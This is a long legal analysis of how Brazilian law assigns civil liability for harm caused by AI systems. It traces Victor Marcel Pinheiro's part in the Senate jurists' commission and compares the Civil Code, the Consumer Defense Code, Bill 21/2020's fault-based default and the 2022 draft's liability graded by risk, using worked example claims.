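# Victor Marcel Pinheiro and civil liability for AI harms in Brazil

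## Victor Marcel Pinheiro and the liability rules Brazil already has

Victor Marcel Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer, academic and Senate civil servant who in 2022 sat on the commission of jurists that drafted a law on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Federal Senate. The commission's work covered civil liability, the branch of private law that settles who must pay when someone suffers damage. Three legislative texts have treated liability for AI differently. Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021, made liability depend on fault by default. The commission's 2022 draft graded liability by level of risk. Bill 2338/2023 began as that draft, and the Senate passed it with changes in December 2024. It went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Brazilian courts apply the general rules for any kind of damage to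 AI cases wherever no special statute governs them.

### Pinheiro on the commission

Rodrigo Pacheco, then President of the Senate, created the commission by an act of 2022. It had 120 days to prepare a text that could replace three pending AI bills, including Bill 21/2020. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), chaired the 18-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, in charge of the report. At the opening meeting on 30 March, Pinheiro introduced himself as a public servant at the Senate, a lawyer and an academic, according to the minutes and transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Senator Eduardo Gomes, who opened the meeting, said that the members came from universities, legal practice and public service. Pinheiro's description of himself covered all three, but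 nobody explained why the Senate had chosen him in particular.

His short speech that day was about how to approach AI regulation in general. He asked his colleagues not to lose sight of the political side of a very technical subject, and he agreed with another member, Ana Frazão, that regulating AI means managing trade-offs. He said that no country had yet settled on a model Brazil could copy, so the commission should look to Brazil's experience with its internet law (Marco Civil da Internet), its data protection law (LGPD) and its Constitution. He added that surveys show Brazilians are comparatively distrustful of state institutions, which makes it harder to write rules for AI in government.

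At that meeting, Gomes asked how the law should identify who is responsible for an event that AI causes or mediates. Filipe Medon, another member, urged the commission to reject any single liability regime fixed in advance. Pinheiro did not comment on either point.

His second recorded contribution was at the public hearing of 29 April 2022. The hearing took place in a committee room of the Senate's Annex II, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Pinheiro joined by video and, with fellow member Mariana Valente, moderated the first panel, on the economic and social benefits of AI. In his opening words, recorded in Senado Federal's *Reunião 29/04/2022* (2022), he said he expected the speakers to show many benefits and some of the risks, in fields from shopping and health care to free expression and democracy.

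Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, an industry adviser speaking for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, wanted liability rules to depend on a system's level of risk, and the level of risk to depend on the system's purpose. He cited as a precedent a 2020 European Parliament resolution that kept fault-based liability for low-risk systems. When Pinheiro's turn came to ask a question, he asked instead about a person's right to learn why an AI system made a particular decision about them. He recalled that the Cadastro Positivo law of 2011, which governs registers of borrowers' payment histories, and later STJ decisions had brought some progress on profiling, the sorting of people into categories by their behaviour. He asked what companies had learned from having to explain credit scores and profiles. Samanta Oliveira, data protection officer of the online marketplace Mercado Livre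 in Brazil, answered that banks and payment firms already send credit bureaus information in a standard format, which the bureaus use to build their scoring models. She saw an opportunity there but had no time to explain it.

Pinheiro does not say in either of these contributions who should pay for AI damage. He did not speak on the commission's civil liability panel on 13 May 2022, and no signed article by him on the subject has been found. The commission's draft is a collective work, so it cannot be taken as a statement of his own view.

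His question about explanations is relevant to liability, although he did not make that connection. A person who cannot find out why a system turned her down will struggle to show that anyone was careless. How much that hurts her claim depends on what the law requires her to prove.

### Fault and risk in the Civil Code

Civil liability in Brazil starts with the Civil Code (Law 10,406 of 2002), the country's general private law. Under article 186, a person who violates a right and causes damage to someone else, through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence, commits an unlawful act. The damage may be purely moral, the Brazilian term for non-financial harm such as humiliation. Under article 927, whoever causes damage by an unlawful act must repair it. Together, the two articles create fault-based liability, so the victim must prove the damage, that the defendant's conduct caused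 it, and that the conduct was negligent, imprudent or intentional.

The sole paragraph of Article 927 adds strict liability. A defendant must pay damages regardless of fault if a statute provides for it, or if the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, puts the rights of others at risk. Nearly every activity carries some risk, and Congress did not define how much is enough, so how broadly the clause applies depends on how judges interpret it.

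The four private-law specialists at the hearing of 13 May differed somewhat in how they read it (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, tied it to habitual activities that bring disproportionate risks. Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, required less. In his view, the activity need not be dangerous in the ordinary sense as long as it can cause numerous or serious harms, and an AI system that discriminates against people would qualify. Gisela Sampaio, a law professor and practising lawyer, looked at the individual application, since software that recommends a medical treatment can do far more harm than software that recommends a film.

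Mulholland also told the commission that scholars have developed the risk clause at length but that courts have seldom applied it. A claimant may therefore have most of the literature on her side but few judgments to cite.

Other rules lead to strict liability without the risk clause. Mulholland pointed out that the Constitution already imposes it on public bodies, so a citizen harmed by a government system need not prove fault. Rosenvald wanted to extend the Civil Code's rule that employers are liable for damage their employees cause at work, even if they chose and supervised them well. He argued that a company benefits from delegating a task to an algorithm just as it would from delegating it to a human assistant, and should be liable in the same way. The analogy is attractive, but he cited no Brazilian judgment that adopts it.

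### Consumers and bystanders

Under the Consumer Defense Code (Law 8,078 of 1990), consumers don't have to prove fault in most disputes with businesses. Article 12 makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers strictly liable for damage that defects in their products cause to consumers, and article 14 applies the same standard to defects in services. Under both articles, a product or service is defective if it lacks the safety that a consumer can legitimately expect. Inadequate information about its use and risks also counts as a defect. Self-employed professionals such as doctors are an exception, since the fourth paragraph of article 14 makes them liable only if the victim proves fault.

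A business can still avoid liability by proving that the product or service had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. A manufacturer can also avoid it by proving that it never put the product on the market. Proving that it took care is not a defence, so a battery maker with excellent quality control is still liable for a fire caused by one faulty battery.

Article 17 extends this protection to every victim of the accident by treating them all as consumers. If the battery also burns a neighbour's wall, the neighbour can sue the manufacturer under article 12, even though he bought nothing.

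Sampaio used two examples to show how these rules apply to different people involved with an AI system. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from a medical app remains liable on the basis of fault and cannot avoid liability by blaming the app. The owner of a driverless car is probably worse off, because the STJ already holds car owners strictly liable, together with the driver, for the negligence of people to whom they lend their cars. Sampaio expected courts to treat self-driving cars in much the same way. She thought the Consumer Defense Code would cover most of the companies that make and sell AI systems.

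The code's requirement of a defect is the part that fits AI least well. Rosenvald warned that a supplier could say its machine had worked perfectly and that the damage came from the machine's own unforeseeable learning. If a court accepted that argument, it would find no defect and nobody would pay. He proposed judging defects by what the supplier should have built in, such as an automatic shutdown and software updates for as long as the product stays on the market. Mulholland suggested that a system whose decisions nobody can explain is defective for that reason alone, at least where the opacity goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. Under her suggestion, the explanations Pinheiro had asked about would bear directly on liability. Both ideas are scholars' proposals, and the text of the code does not settle either one.

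Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, was the most confident of the four that AI creates no gap in the law. He saw it as a tool people use in activities that already have rules. Rosenvald conceded that the protection is scattered across several statutes. All four nevertheless advised the commission to keep liability out of a general AI bill. They were all liability scholars, and Sampaio acknowledged that a specialist in a particular sector might see this differently.

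### Who has to prove what

Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure (Law 13,105 of 2015) sets the ordinary burden of proof. The claimant must prove the facts on which her right rests, and the defendant must prove any facts that would block or extinguish it. A judge may shift the burden if one side would find its proof impossible or excessively difficult, or if the other side can obtain the evidence more easily. The judge must give reasons and let the party that receives the burden try to meet it, and may not shift the burden if that party could not possibly meet it.

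Under article 6, VIII of the Consumer Defense Code, the judge may also reverse the burden of proof in a consumer's favour if her allegation is plausible or if she is at a disadvantage, for instance because she lacks the technical knowledge to prove her case. She seldom needs this help to establish a defect, since articles 12 and 14 already require the supplier to prove that there was none, but it can matter a good deal for the causal link.

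Causation may well be the harder problem with AI. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, asked the panel of 13 May how anyone could prove damage from opaque systems under any liability regime. Mulholland and Sampaio both replied that the link between system and damage would be harder to prove than the damage itself, and Sampaio expected particular difficulty where a human decision also contributed. Rosenvald put his hopes in collective lawsuits. He mentioned a case in which prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro sued a company for varying its prices and blocking customers according to location. The need for transparency in that case conflicted with the company's trade secrets, an obstacle that a consumer suing alone would have had little chance of overcoming.

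### One claim under three standards

Suppose an AI system causes a loss of R$ 30,000 and the victim has proved the damage and the causal link, so only the defendant's care is in dispute. The comparison covers fault-based liability, strict liability and presumed fault, under which the court assumes the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise. Rosenvald described presumed fault to the commission as an intermediate solution that can work when finding out what went wrong requires an expert examination.

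| Evidence about the defendant's care | Fault-based liability | Presumed fault | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim proves negligence | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 |
| Neither side proves anything | R$ 0 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 |
| The defendant proves due care | R$ 0 | R$ 0 | R$ 30,000 |

A victim who can prove negligence recovers full damages under any liability standard, so the choice of standard matters only when she cannot prove it. This will happen often with AI. Mulholland objected to fault-based liability because the victim carries the burden of proof, and the facts she needs may be hidden in an opaque system.

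If neither side can prove anything, the victim recovers either all of the R$ 30,000 or none of it, depending on who had the burden of proof on negligence. A judge who reverses that burden in a fault-based case therefore produces the same result as presumed fault. But presumed fault applies from the start, while a reversal under article 373 depends on the judge, and the victim has to decide whether to sue before she knows if she will get one.

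A careful defendant pays only under strict liability. For claims under the Consumer Defense Code, the last column also assumes that the supplier has failed to prove there was no defect.

### Three claimants

We can test the bills with three invented cases. In each, the claimant has lost R$ 30,000 and can prove the damage and the causal link, but nobody can establish whether the party that ran the system took due care.

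A company's AI hiring system misreads a woman's diploma as incomplete and rejects her job application. The company's records show that she would otherwise have got the job, and she loses R$ 30,000 in wages before she finds another. She bought nothing from the company, so her claim against it starts from the Civil Code. She recovers nothing unless a court reverses the burden of proof or accepts that automated hiring is a risky activity under article 927.

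A small firm makes printed boxes for a food manufacturer, whose stock-forecasting system greatly overstates demand for the next quarter. The manufacturer passes the forecast on, and the firm prints R$ 30,000 worth of boxes that the manufacturer never orders and no one else can use. The firm is the seller, which makes it hard to present as a consumer, so it too has to begin with the Civil Code. A court would probably find that forecasting stock poses less risk to other people's rights than screening job applicants does.

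A shopper asks the AI system on a retailer's website which charger fits her electric bicycle. The system recommends the wrong one, the battery catches fire, and the repairs to her kitchen cost R$ 30,000. She is a consumer, and the faulty advice was part of the retailer's service. Under article 14 the retailer has to pay her unless it proves that the service had no defect or that she or a third party was solely to blame.

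## Bill 21/2020 and fault as the general rule

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020 in early 2020, as Krost notes in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*. His original text did not choose between fault-based and strict liability. Under its article 9, anyone developing or operating an AI system had to answer for the system's decisions "as provided by law", which seems to have left liability to the existing codes. Data Privacy Brasil, a privacy school and research association that sent the Chamber comments on the original bill, reproduces that wording in a technical note. The Chamber later rewrote the bill to make fault the default and passed it on 29 September 2021, according to Palhares (2021) in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*.

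### Article 6, VI, clause by clause

Article 6 of the text that passed, published by Câmara dos Deputados (2023), lists six guidelines for public authorities to follow when they regulate AI. Under item VI, rules on the liability of those who develop and operate AI systems must rest on fault, unless a legal provision states otherwise. The rules must also take account of each agent's actual participation, the specific damage to be avoided or remedied, and how agents can show that they comply with the law through reasonable efforts, in line with international standards and best market practice.

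Item VI is therefore an instruction to people who write rules. Article 8 left the details to federal bodies with expertise in each sector, which would establish "rights, duties and responsibilities". A health regulator drafting rules for diagnostic software, for example, would have had to make fault the general basis for liability. It is less clear how a judge should have decided an ordinary lawsuit if no regulator had written rules. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), stays close to the bill's wording in stating that rules on liability must, "as a rule", be based on fault. The bill's critics went further and treated item VI as the standard regime for AI damage. Defendants would surely have done the same, so the rest of this section assumes that courts would have accepted that reading.

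The clause on participation matters because several companies are often involved in one system. One may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third put it to use. Under item VI, each would be liable for what it had done.

The clause on reasonable efforts affects what counts as fault. Article 4 encouraged self-regulation and allowed codes of conduct and good-practice guides to serve as indications of compliance. Under article 8, sector bodies would also recognise self-regulatory institutions. An industry could therefore have written much of the standard courts would use to judge its members. Following the code would not have guaranteed that a company won, but it would have been a good defence against a negligence claim.

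None of this shifted the burden of proof. A regulator might have relied on the words "can demonstrate" to require agents to show their compliance, but item VI did not presume fault, so the victim still had to prove it.

### Consumers, public bodies and what was left

Two paragraphs of article 6 made exceptions to the general rule of fault for large groups of cases. Under paragraph 3, an agent was liable to consumers regardless of fault whenever the use of AI involved a consumer relationship. This mostly repeated the Consumer Defense Code, except that it limited the agent's liability to its "actual participation" in the harmful event.

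That limit could have cost consumers money. Under Article 7 of the Consumer Defense Code, everyone responsible for a harm is jointly liable, so a consumer can collect the whole sum from whichever company is easiest to sue. Paragraph 3 also required respect for the code, so a judge might have kept joint liability. But a retailer could have argued that the newer and more specific rule capped what it owed.

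Paragraph 4 required public bodies and private companies providing public services to pay for damage their agents caused to third parties. They could then recover the money from the person responsible if that person had acted with intent or fault. The Constitution already contains this rule. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, applies it to people whom the police arrest after a facial recognition error. Brazilian courts have long held the state strictly liable for jailing the wrong person, and Gastaldo, a state attorney in São Paulo, sees no reason to treat an automated mistake differently.

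He also considers the British Post Office, whose accounting software, Horizon, recorded payments that nobody had made. The errors led to the conviction of more than 900 franchisees who ran branches, and the defect took 16 years to come to light. Gastaldo argues that in Brazil the constitutional rule would have made the company strictly liable to the franchisees. Like the box maker in the earlier example, they were small businesses in a commercial relationship. The default rule of fault would have applied to their claims if the Post Office had not provided a public service.

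Gastaldo lists other statutes that impose strict liability, covering railways, aviation and nuclear energy. Item VI did not affect them because each is plainly a legal provision to the contrary.

The default rule of fault applied mainly to private disputes in which the victim was not a consumer, namely claims by job applicants and employees against companies and claims between businesses. Claims against self-employed professionals such as doctors already depended on fault. The default was thus much narrower than its wording suggests, but it still covered decisions that can seriously harm a person.

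### The three claimants under the bill

The rejected job applicant would have had to prove that somebody was careless. She might have tried to show that the employer never tested the system on diplomas like hers, or that it ignored earlier mistakes. The evidence would be in the employer's and developer's records. Under Article 5, both were expected to document how they managed the system, but the article gave her no right to see the documents. At most, she could have asked for the general criteria behind the system, which would not explain why it misread her diploma. She could have done so only if the system posed a significant potential risk to fundamental rights and if trade secrets did not prevent disclosure.

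As under existing law, she recovers nothing unless a judge reverses the burden of proof or applies the Civil Code's risk clause. Item VI would have made both routes harder, because the employer could have cited the default rule of fault against the risk clause and an industry code against the claim of negligence. If she had also sued the developer, each company would have had a reason to argue that the other's participation was what mattered.

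The box maker would have needed the food manufacturer's records of how the forecasting system had performed before, who checked its output, and whether anyone noticed that the figure was far too high. It could hardly have claimed a risk to fundamental rights, so it probably could not have relied even on the general criteria. It recovers nothing, which is also the most likely result under the Civil Code alone.

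The shopper would not have had to prove anyone's carelessness. The retailer would have had to prove one of the Consumer Defense Code's defences, using its own records of the conversation and its product data. Her difficulty would have been recovering the full amount. Suppose a court put the retailer's participation at 40% and the developer's at 60%. If paragraph 3 limited the retailer's liability to its share, the retailer would owe her R$ 12,000, and she would have to pursue a developer she had never dealt with for the other R$ 18,000. If liability were joint, the retailer would pay her the full R$ 30,000 and then seek the developer's share from the developer. The bill did not state who had to prove the percentages.

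### The case for the rule

The deputies put their reasons into the bill's opening articles. Article 3 listed higher productivity, greater competitiveness and a place for Brazil in global value chains among its aims. Article 4 added free enterprise and the freedom of business models. Under article 6, authorities were to write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary". They were also to weigh a system's risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. For low-risk uses, they were to encourage innovation with flexible methods.

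A default rule of fault-based liability fits this programme because a developer that takes proper care does not pay for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented, and can enter the market without setting money aside for them. In February 2022 a group of jurists defended this position in an article for the legal news site Consultor Jurídico. According to Gastaldo, they argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in the technology and to use it.

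Paragraph 3 weakens the argument because it kept strict liability in consumer cases. A small company selling a chatbot to the public would have gained little from item VI beyond the possible cap on its share of liability. Item VI would mostly have benefited companies that sell AI to other businesses or use it on people who are not their customers.

The participation clause gave small developers a better argument. At the hearing of 29 April 2022, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil warned that a single product can contain dozens of AI systems from different suppliers, some of them start-ups that contribute very little, and that a regime that ignored this could hurt the weakest companies in the chain (Senado Federal). He was talking about inspections and penalties, but the same reasoning applies to damages. This reasoning does not require fault-based liability, because a court can also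 divide strict liability by participation, which seems to have been the intent of paragraph 3.

A general fault rule was also attractive because it promised legal certainty. Article 9 reserved AI legislation to the federal government so that the law would be uniform across the country, and a single default lets companies know which liability rule generally applies to them. Camargo told the commission that uncertainty raises the cost of investment and that courts take a long time to settle on an interpretation, so he argued for a strong regulator and clear rules. Item VI offered little clarity, however, because its main exception left courts to decide which other laws counted.

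### Whether the open letter's objections hold

On 27 October 2021, four weeks after the vote, a group of jurists published an open letter asking the Senate to reconsider item VI. In Gastaldo's summary, they argued that the item endangered victims' right to compensation, that it would leave nobody liable, and that victims would find it practically impossible to prove fault anywhere in the chain of development and operation.

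The second objection goes too far. Consumers and people harmed by public bodies could still rely on strict liability, and these two groups probably include most people who deal with AI systems in daily life.

The objection about proof is much stronger, and it describes the job applicant's position exactly. Gastaldo writes that as railways, cars and aircraft multiplied accidents, victims could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a company. Courts first became lenient about evidence of fault, then began to presume it, and legislators eventually dropped the requirement for many activities. He calls a return to fault for AI an unjustifiable step backwards. But fault was already the general rule of the Civil Code, and the applicant would have faced the same problem without the bill. Item VI would have left her worse off only to the extent that it weakened the risk clause in article 927.

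On its wording, the exception in item VI, "unless a legal provision states otherwise", preserved article 927's clause on liability without fault. Article 927 is a legal provision, and item VI does not limit the exception to laws about particular sectors.

A defendant could still have argued that item VI displaced the Civil Code's risk clause. Item VI was newer than the Civil Code and dealt specifically with AI. The deputies had written separate paragraphs for consumers and public bodies but none for risky activities. Article 4 also named five statutes with which AI law had to be in harmony, including the Consumer Defense Code but not the Civil Code. Finally, if the risk clause applied as before, the fault default would seem to change nothing.

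This last point is the most serious, but item VI would still have bound regulators, who could not have introduced strict liability for automated hiring, for example, without a statute. Item VI was newer, but that does not prove much either, because an exception for other laws would be nearly useless if it excluded all the older ones. The reading that keeps the risk clause is therefore better.

It would not have removed the danger, however, because courts seldom apply the clause. A judge already reluctant to call automated hiring a risky activity could have cited a law that made fault the starting point for AI. So the jurists were right to worry about people like the applicant, even if they overstated how many others would be worse off.

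André Lucas Fernandes, of a law and technology institute in Recife, called the choice between fault and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy. He made this argument in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (2022), which he sent to the commission after its May hearings. Bill 21/2020 supports his view to some extent, since it contained both kinds of liability.

### Data Privacy Brasil and the missing records

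Data Privacy Brasil argued that the bill relied too heavily on unenforceable principles, and it wanted firmer obligations alongside them. It did not discuss fault-based liability or propose changing the line about answering for a system's decisions "as provided by law".

The most important proposal was to require an impact report before anyone put a high-risk system into use. The original bill already defined such a report and let governments request its publication. Data Privacy Brasil wanted the report to be public and to describe how the system worked, which personal data it used and where they came from, how its makers had assessed the risks, and what reviews and audits they had done. People affected by the system would help prepare the report.

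If the employer had published such a report, the job applicant could have checked before suing whether anyone had tested the system for the kind of error that led to her rejection. A report that didn't mention testing would not prove negligence, but she could offer it to a judge as evidence.

The Chamber instead removed the impact report. In its place, paragraph 2 of article 6 allowed public authorities, but not victims, to request information about safety measures in high-risk cases, subject to trade secrets. The Chamber also dropped a provision giving people access to clear information about the criteria and procedures of systems that adversely affected them, and kept only the narrower right to information about general criteria.

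Data Privacy Brasil also answered the argument from legal certainty by pointing to Brazil's data protection law, which introduced impact reports without setting out a minimum procedure for them. It argued that this omission made the reports harder to put into practice and left companies less sure of what the law required.

### Pinheiro and Bill 21/2020

The Senate began to consider Bill 21/2020 together with other AI bills on 3 February 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. Pinheiro joined the commission the following month, but no statement by him for or against item VI is known.

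He had a chance to discuss the bill at the hearing of 29 April, because others on the panel he moderated brought it up. Samanta Oliveira thought that the bill's provision on general criteria already dealt with part of the transparency problem. Mariane Schettert, who represented service companies, proposed adding training and education to article 4. Mariana Valente, his co-moderator, asked about the bill's rule on data mining (Senado Federal).

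Pinheiro's own question was about explaining individual decisions and did not mention the bill. Such an explanation would have gone further than the general criteria in article 5 and been more useful to someone trying to prove fault, but he did not criticise the article.

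## The jurists' commission draft of 2022 and liability by level of risk

The jurists' commission approved its final report on 1 December 2022 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The report contains a complete draft law, whose chapter on civil liability consists of Articles 27 to 29. Under these articles, fault is no longer the general rule, and what a victim has to prove depends on how risky the AI system is.

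### Articles 27 to 29

The draft, printed in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), places liability on suppliers and operators. A supplier develops an AI system, directly or by commission, to put it on the market or use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not operators, so existing law would still govern the liability of someone who owns a driverless family car.

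Article 27 opens with a rule for every AI system. A supplier or operator that causes damage must repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. The damage can be financial or moral, and can affect one person or a group.

Two paragraphs set the standard of liability. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems, and of the excessive-risk systems that the draft bans, are strictly liable, each "in the measure of its participation in the damage". The banned systems include those that use subliminal techniques to make people endanger their health. For all other systems, the court presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour.

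Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles that could injure people. Suppliers would classify their own systems first, but a public authority could reclassify them and add purposes to the list. Its decisions would also affect damages, because a system newly classified as high-risk would move from presumed fault to strict liability.

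Under article 28, a defendant is not liable if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It is also not liable if it proves that the victim or a third party was solely to blame, or that the harm was caused by an external chance event, meaning one unconnected with the risks of the business. A flood at a data centre might qualify, but a software error would not.

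The absence of a defect is not among these defences. For high-risk systems, article 27 would therefore rule out the argument Rosenvald had feared, that the machine had worked perfectly. For other systems, that argument might still help a supplier show that it had taken due care.

Article 29 keeps consumer disputes under the Consumer Defense Code, "without prejudice" to the draft's other rules, but the code and those rules can conflict. Under the code, Sampaio's doctor with the faulty medical app is liable only if the patient proves fault. But the draft lists medical applications as high-risk, and a doctor who uses one at work is an operator, so article 27 would make the same doctor strictly liable. A court could prefer the code because it has a special rule for self-employed professionals, or the draft because it is newer and deals specifically with AI. The commission did not settle which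 should prevail, although Sampaio had warned it that users such as doctors were the hardest group to bring under a single rule.

### What the four specialists had advised

All four liability specialists at the hearing of 13 May 2022 had advised the commission not to write a chapter like this. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) records their reasons, and the draft addresses some better than others.

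Anderson Schreiber objected that Bill 21/2020 only stated a preference for fault, which a later statute would have to turn into rules. He also thought that choosing one standard for all AI made as little sense as choosing one for every medical technique. The draft avoids both problems because its rules apply directly and vary with risk. But Schreiber also believed that useful liability rules would have to be so detailed that they would overwhelm a general bill, and the draft's three short articles do not resolve that objection.

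Caitlin Mulholland favoured strict liability as the general rule and thought the Civil Code's risk clause already provided it. When Filipe Medon asked about grading liability by risk, she outlined the European approach, with bans for the highest risks, strict liability for high risks, presumed fault for medium risks and ordinary fault for minimal ones. She found it very interesting but premature for Brazil. The commission later adopted most of this scheme without its lowest level, so presumed fault would apply even to a system that recommends films.

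Rosenvald came closest to the eventual draft. To limit judges' discretion, he was willing to add a list of high-risk activities to the risk clause if the list could change with the technology. He also wanted judges to treat exceptionally careful companies better than those that do nothing, even under strict liability. The draft does not reward such care with lower damages. Joining a code of good practice can count as a sign of good faith, but the draft requires only the public authority to consider it, when it sets administrative penalties.

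Sampaio called grading by risk an intelligent idea, but she would have waited for the European debate to develop. Brazil still had few driverless cars, and she thought a future law on those cars alone made more sense. If she had to choose a single standard for developers and manufacturers, she would choose strict liability.

Medon also asked whether strict liability discourages innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Defense Code in 1990, and that industry had kept developing new products and services. Her example is a good answer to the claim that strict liability would stop innovation, but it does not show that strict liability would have no drawbacks.

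### The European model

The draft's two standards closely resemble those in the European Parliament's resolution of October 2020 on civil liability for AI. Rosenvald told the commission that the resolution presumed fault, with a reversed burden of proof, only for low-risk activities. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a Spanish law professor who spoke at the commission's international seminar in June 2022, explained that the resolution attached an explicit list of high-risk systems to give the market certainty.

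The commission did not credit the resolution in its explanatory statement, the introduction to the draft. But Gustavo Xavier de Camargo had cited the resolution at the April hearing, and a research centre at Fundação Getulio Vargas had recommended that the commission grade liability by risk, as in the European proposal. Camargo's association, P&D Brasil, had asked in writing for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and fault-based liability for the rest (Senado Federal).

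The draft is more favourable to victims than the European proposal on which it was modelled. Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, a Portuguese jurist, told the seminar that the European proposal capped compensation for high-risk systems and covered non-financial harm only if it led to a verifiable economic loss. She worried that the caps would be far too low when one system harmed many people. The Brazilian draft has no cap and covers moral damage even without economic loss. It also makes suppliers liable alongside operators, whereas Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell described a European approach centred on the operator, with producers liable for defects.

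Insurance is the main European element missing from the liability chapter. Without it, a victim's chance of being paid depends on the defendant's finances. Mulholland thought compulsory insurance quite suitable, and the other three specialists also supported the idea, although Schreiber and Sampaio thought the details needed much more work.

Barbosa and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell criticised fixed lists of high-risk systems. A list makes the law predictable, but a system can become more dangerous after it reaches the market, or operate together with a riskier one. The authority could update the list in article 17, which partly addresses their criticism, but it would have to consult the public first, so the list would always lag somewhat behind the technology.

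### Why the commission abandoned the fault rule

The commission's explanatory statement sets out the new liability rules and justifies them by the principle behind the whole draft, that obligations should grow with risk. It does not discuss Bill 21/2020's default rule of fault-based liability, so anyone who reads only the statement could complain that the commission discarded that bill without explaining why.

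The complaint is much weaker against the report as a whole. According to the report's summary of the hearings, speakers widely criticised the bill's treatment of liability, and the summary quotes them at length, including Mulholland on the victim's burden of proof. Among the written submissions, the law school FGV Direito SP pointed to the parties' unequal access to information. The group Aires and the university PUCRS supported fault-based liability because it encourages good governance, but only where neither opacity nor trade secrets hindered the victim. Presumed fault is a sensible response to this evidence, because the company usually has the records and can still win by showing it was careful.

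On the other side, the report records that the industry confederation CNI and the insurers' confederation CNSeg wanted fault-based liability, while the banking federation Febraban preferred to leave the matter to existing law. The commission never explains why it found the critics more persuasive, or why it wrote a liability chapter after four specialists had told it not to. Its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, said when presenting the report that the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions collected (Senado Federal). There was no consensus on liability, however, and an average of opinions is a weak reason for the commission's choices.

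It is also unclear who wrote the chapter. The commission had five subgroups, on principles, rights and governance, risk, innovation, and enforcement, and none was named for liability. Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, thanked Pinheiro by name among the members who had been very active in the discussions and drafting, but he was not one of the five coordinators she thanked. Her thanks are evidence that he contributed to the draft, but not that he worked on articles 27 to 29 or agreed with them.

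In its explanatory statement, the commission rejected the idea of a trade-off between protecting rights and economic development, whereas Pinheiro had agreed at its first meeting that regulating AI means managing trade-offs. These positions may be compatible, since the statement defines a trade-off as a choice between two mutually exclusive things. But strict liability moves costs from victims to companies, and the commission could have defended that choice more openly.

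### Whether the reversed burden covers causation

The second paragraph of article 27 presumes fault and reverses the burden of proof. Presuming fault already makes the defendant prove that it took care. A victim could therefore argue that the reversal must add something, and that the defendant also has to disprove the causal link.

The narrower reading, limited to fault, is better because the paragraph presumes the fault of the agent "causing the damage", so the victim must first show who that was. The wider reading would also have a strange result. Since the paragraph on high-risk systems does not reverse the burden of proof, a rejected job applicant would have to prove causation, while someone harmed by a film recommendation would not.

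On that reading, the draft leaves the victim with the hardest problem, which is proving causation. David Vladeck, an American law professor, told the June seminar about Toyota cars in the United States that had accelerated unexpectedly. He said that even NASA could not determine whether software had caused the acceleration. A presumption that the manufacturer was careless does not help a driver who cannot show that the car's software caused the crash.

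Eike Gräf, another speaker at the seminar, described a European directive then in preparation that would ease victims' burden of proof and give them better access to information. Barbosa doubted that presuming causation would achieve much, because defendants could easily rebut the presumption. She proposed asking whose area of risk the damage fell within. An operator who took on a system's risks would then, in principle, be liable for the resulting harm.

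The draft helps claimants prove causation mainly through its rules on information. Under article 8, a person affected by an AI system can ask for the main factors behind a decision, the data used and how far the system contributed to it. The company must answer free of charge within 15 days, a deadline it can extend once. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems must also use tools that automatically record how the system runs. Explanations like those Pinheiro had asked about in April could give a claimant evidence of causation before she sues. Article 8 has no express exception for trade secrets, whereas the weaker right in Bill 21/2020 does.

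### Who bears the loss if one company cannot pay

Suppose a high-risk system causes a loss of R$ 30,000, and a court attributes 70% of it to the developer and 30% to the operator. Article 27 makes each liable "in the measure of its participation". If that phrase limits what the victim can collect from each company and the developer is insolvent, she cannot recover the developer's R$ 21,000 share from the operator.

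| Situation | Developer pays | Operator pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, both solvent | R$ 21,000 | R$ 9,000 | R$ 30,000 |
| Separate shares, developer insolvent | R$ 0 | R$ 9,000 | R$ 9,000 |
| Joint liability, developer insolvent | R$ 0 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 |

Existing law is more favorable to the victim on this point. Article 942 of the Civil Code makes everyone who shares in causing a harm jointly liable, as the Consumer Defense Code does for suppliers. Rosenvald had praised strict liability because it lets the victim collect first and leaves the companies to argue about fault among themselves later (Senado Federal).

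A victim could argue that the draft works in the same way. Article 27 begins by requiring full reparation, and the phrase about participation might only govern how the companies later divide the compensation among themselves. The phrase is also missing from the paragraph on presumed fault, so a literal reading would let the victim of a low-risk system collect full compensation from one company but require the victim of a high-risk system to pursue each company for its share.

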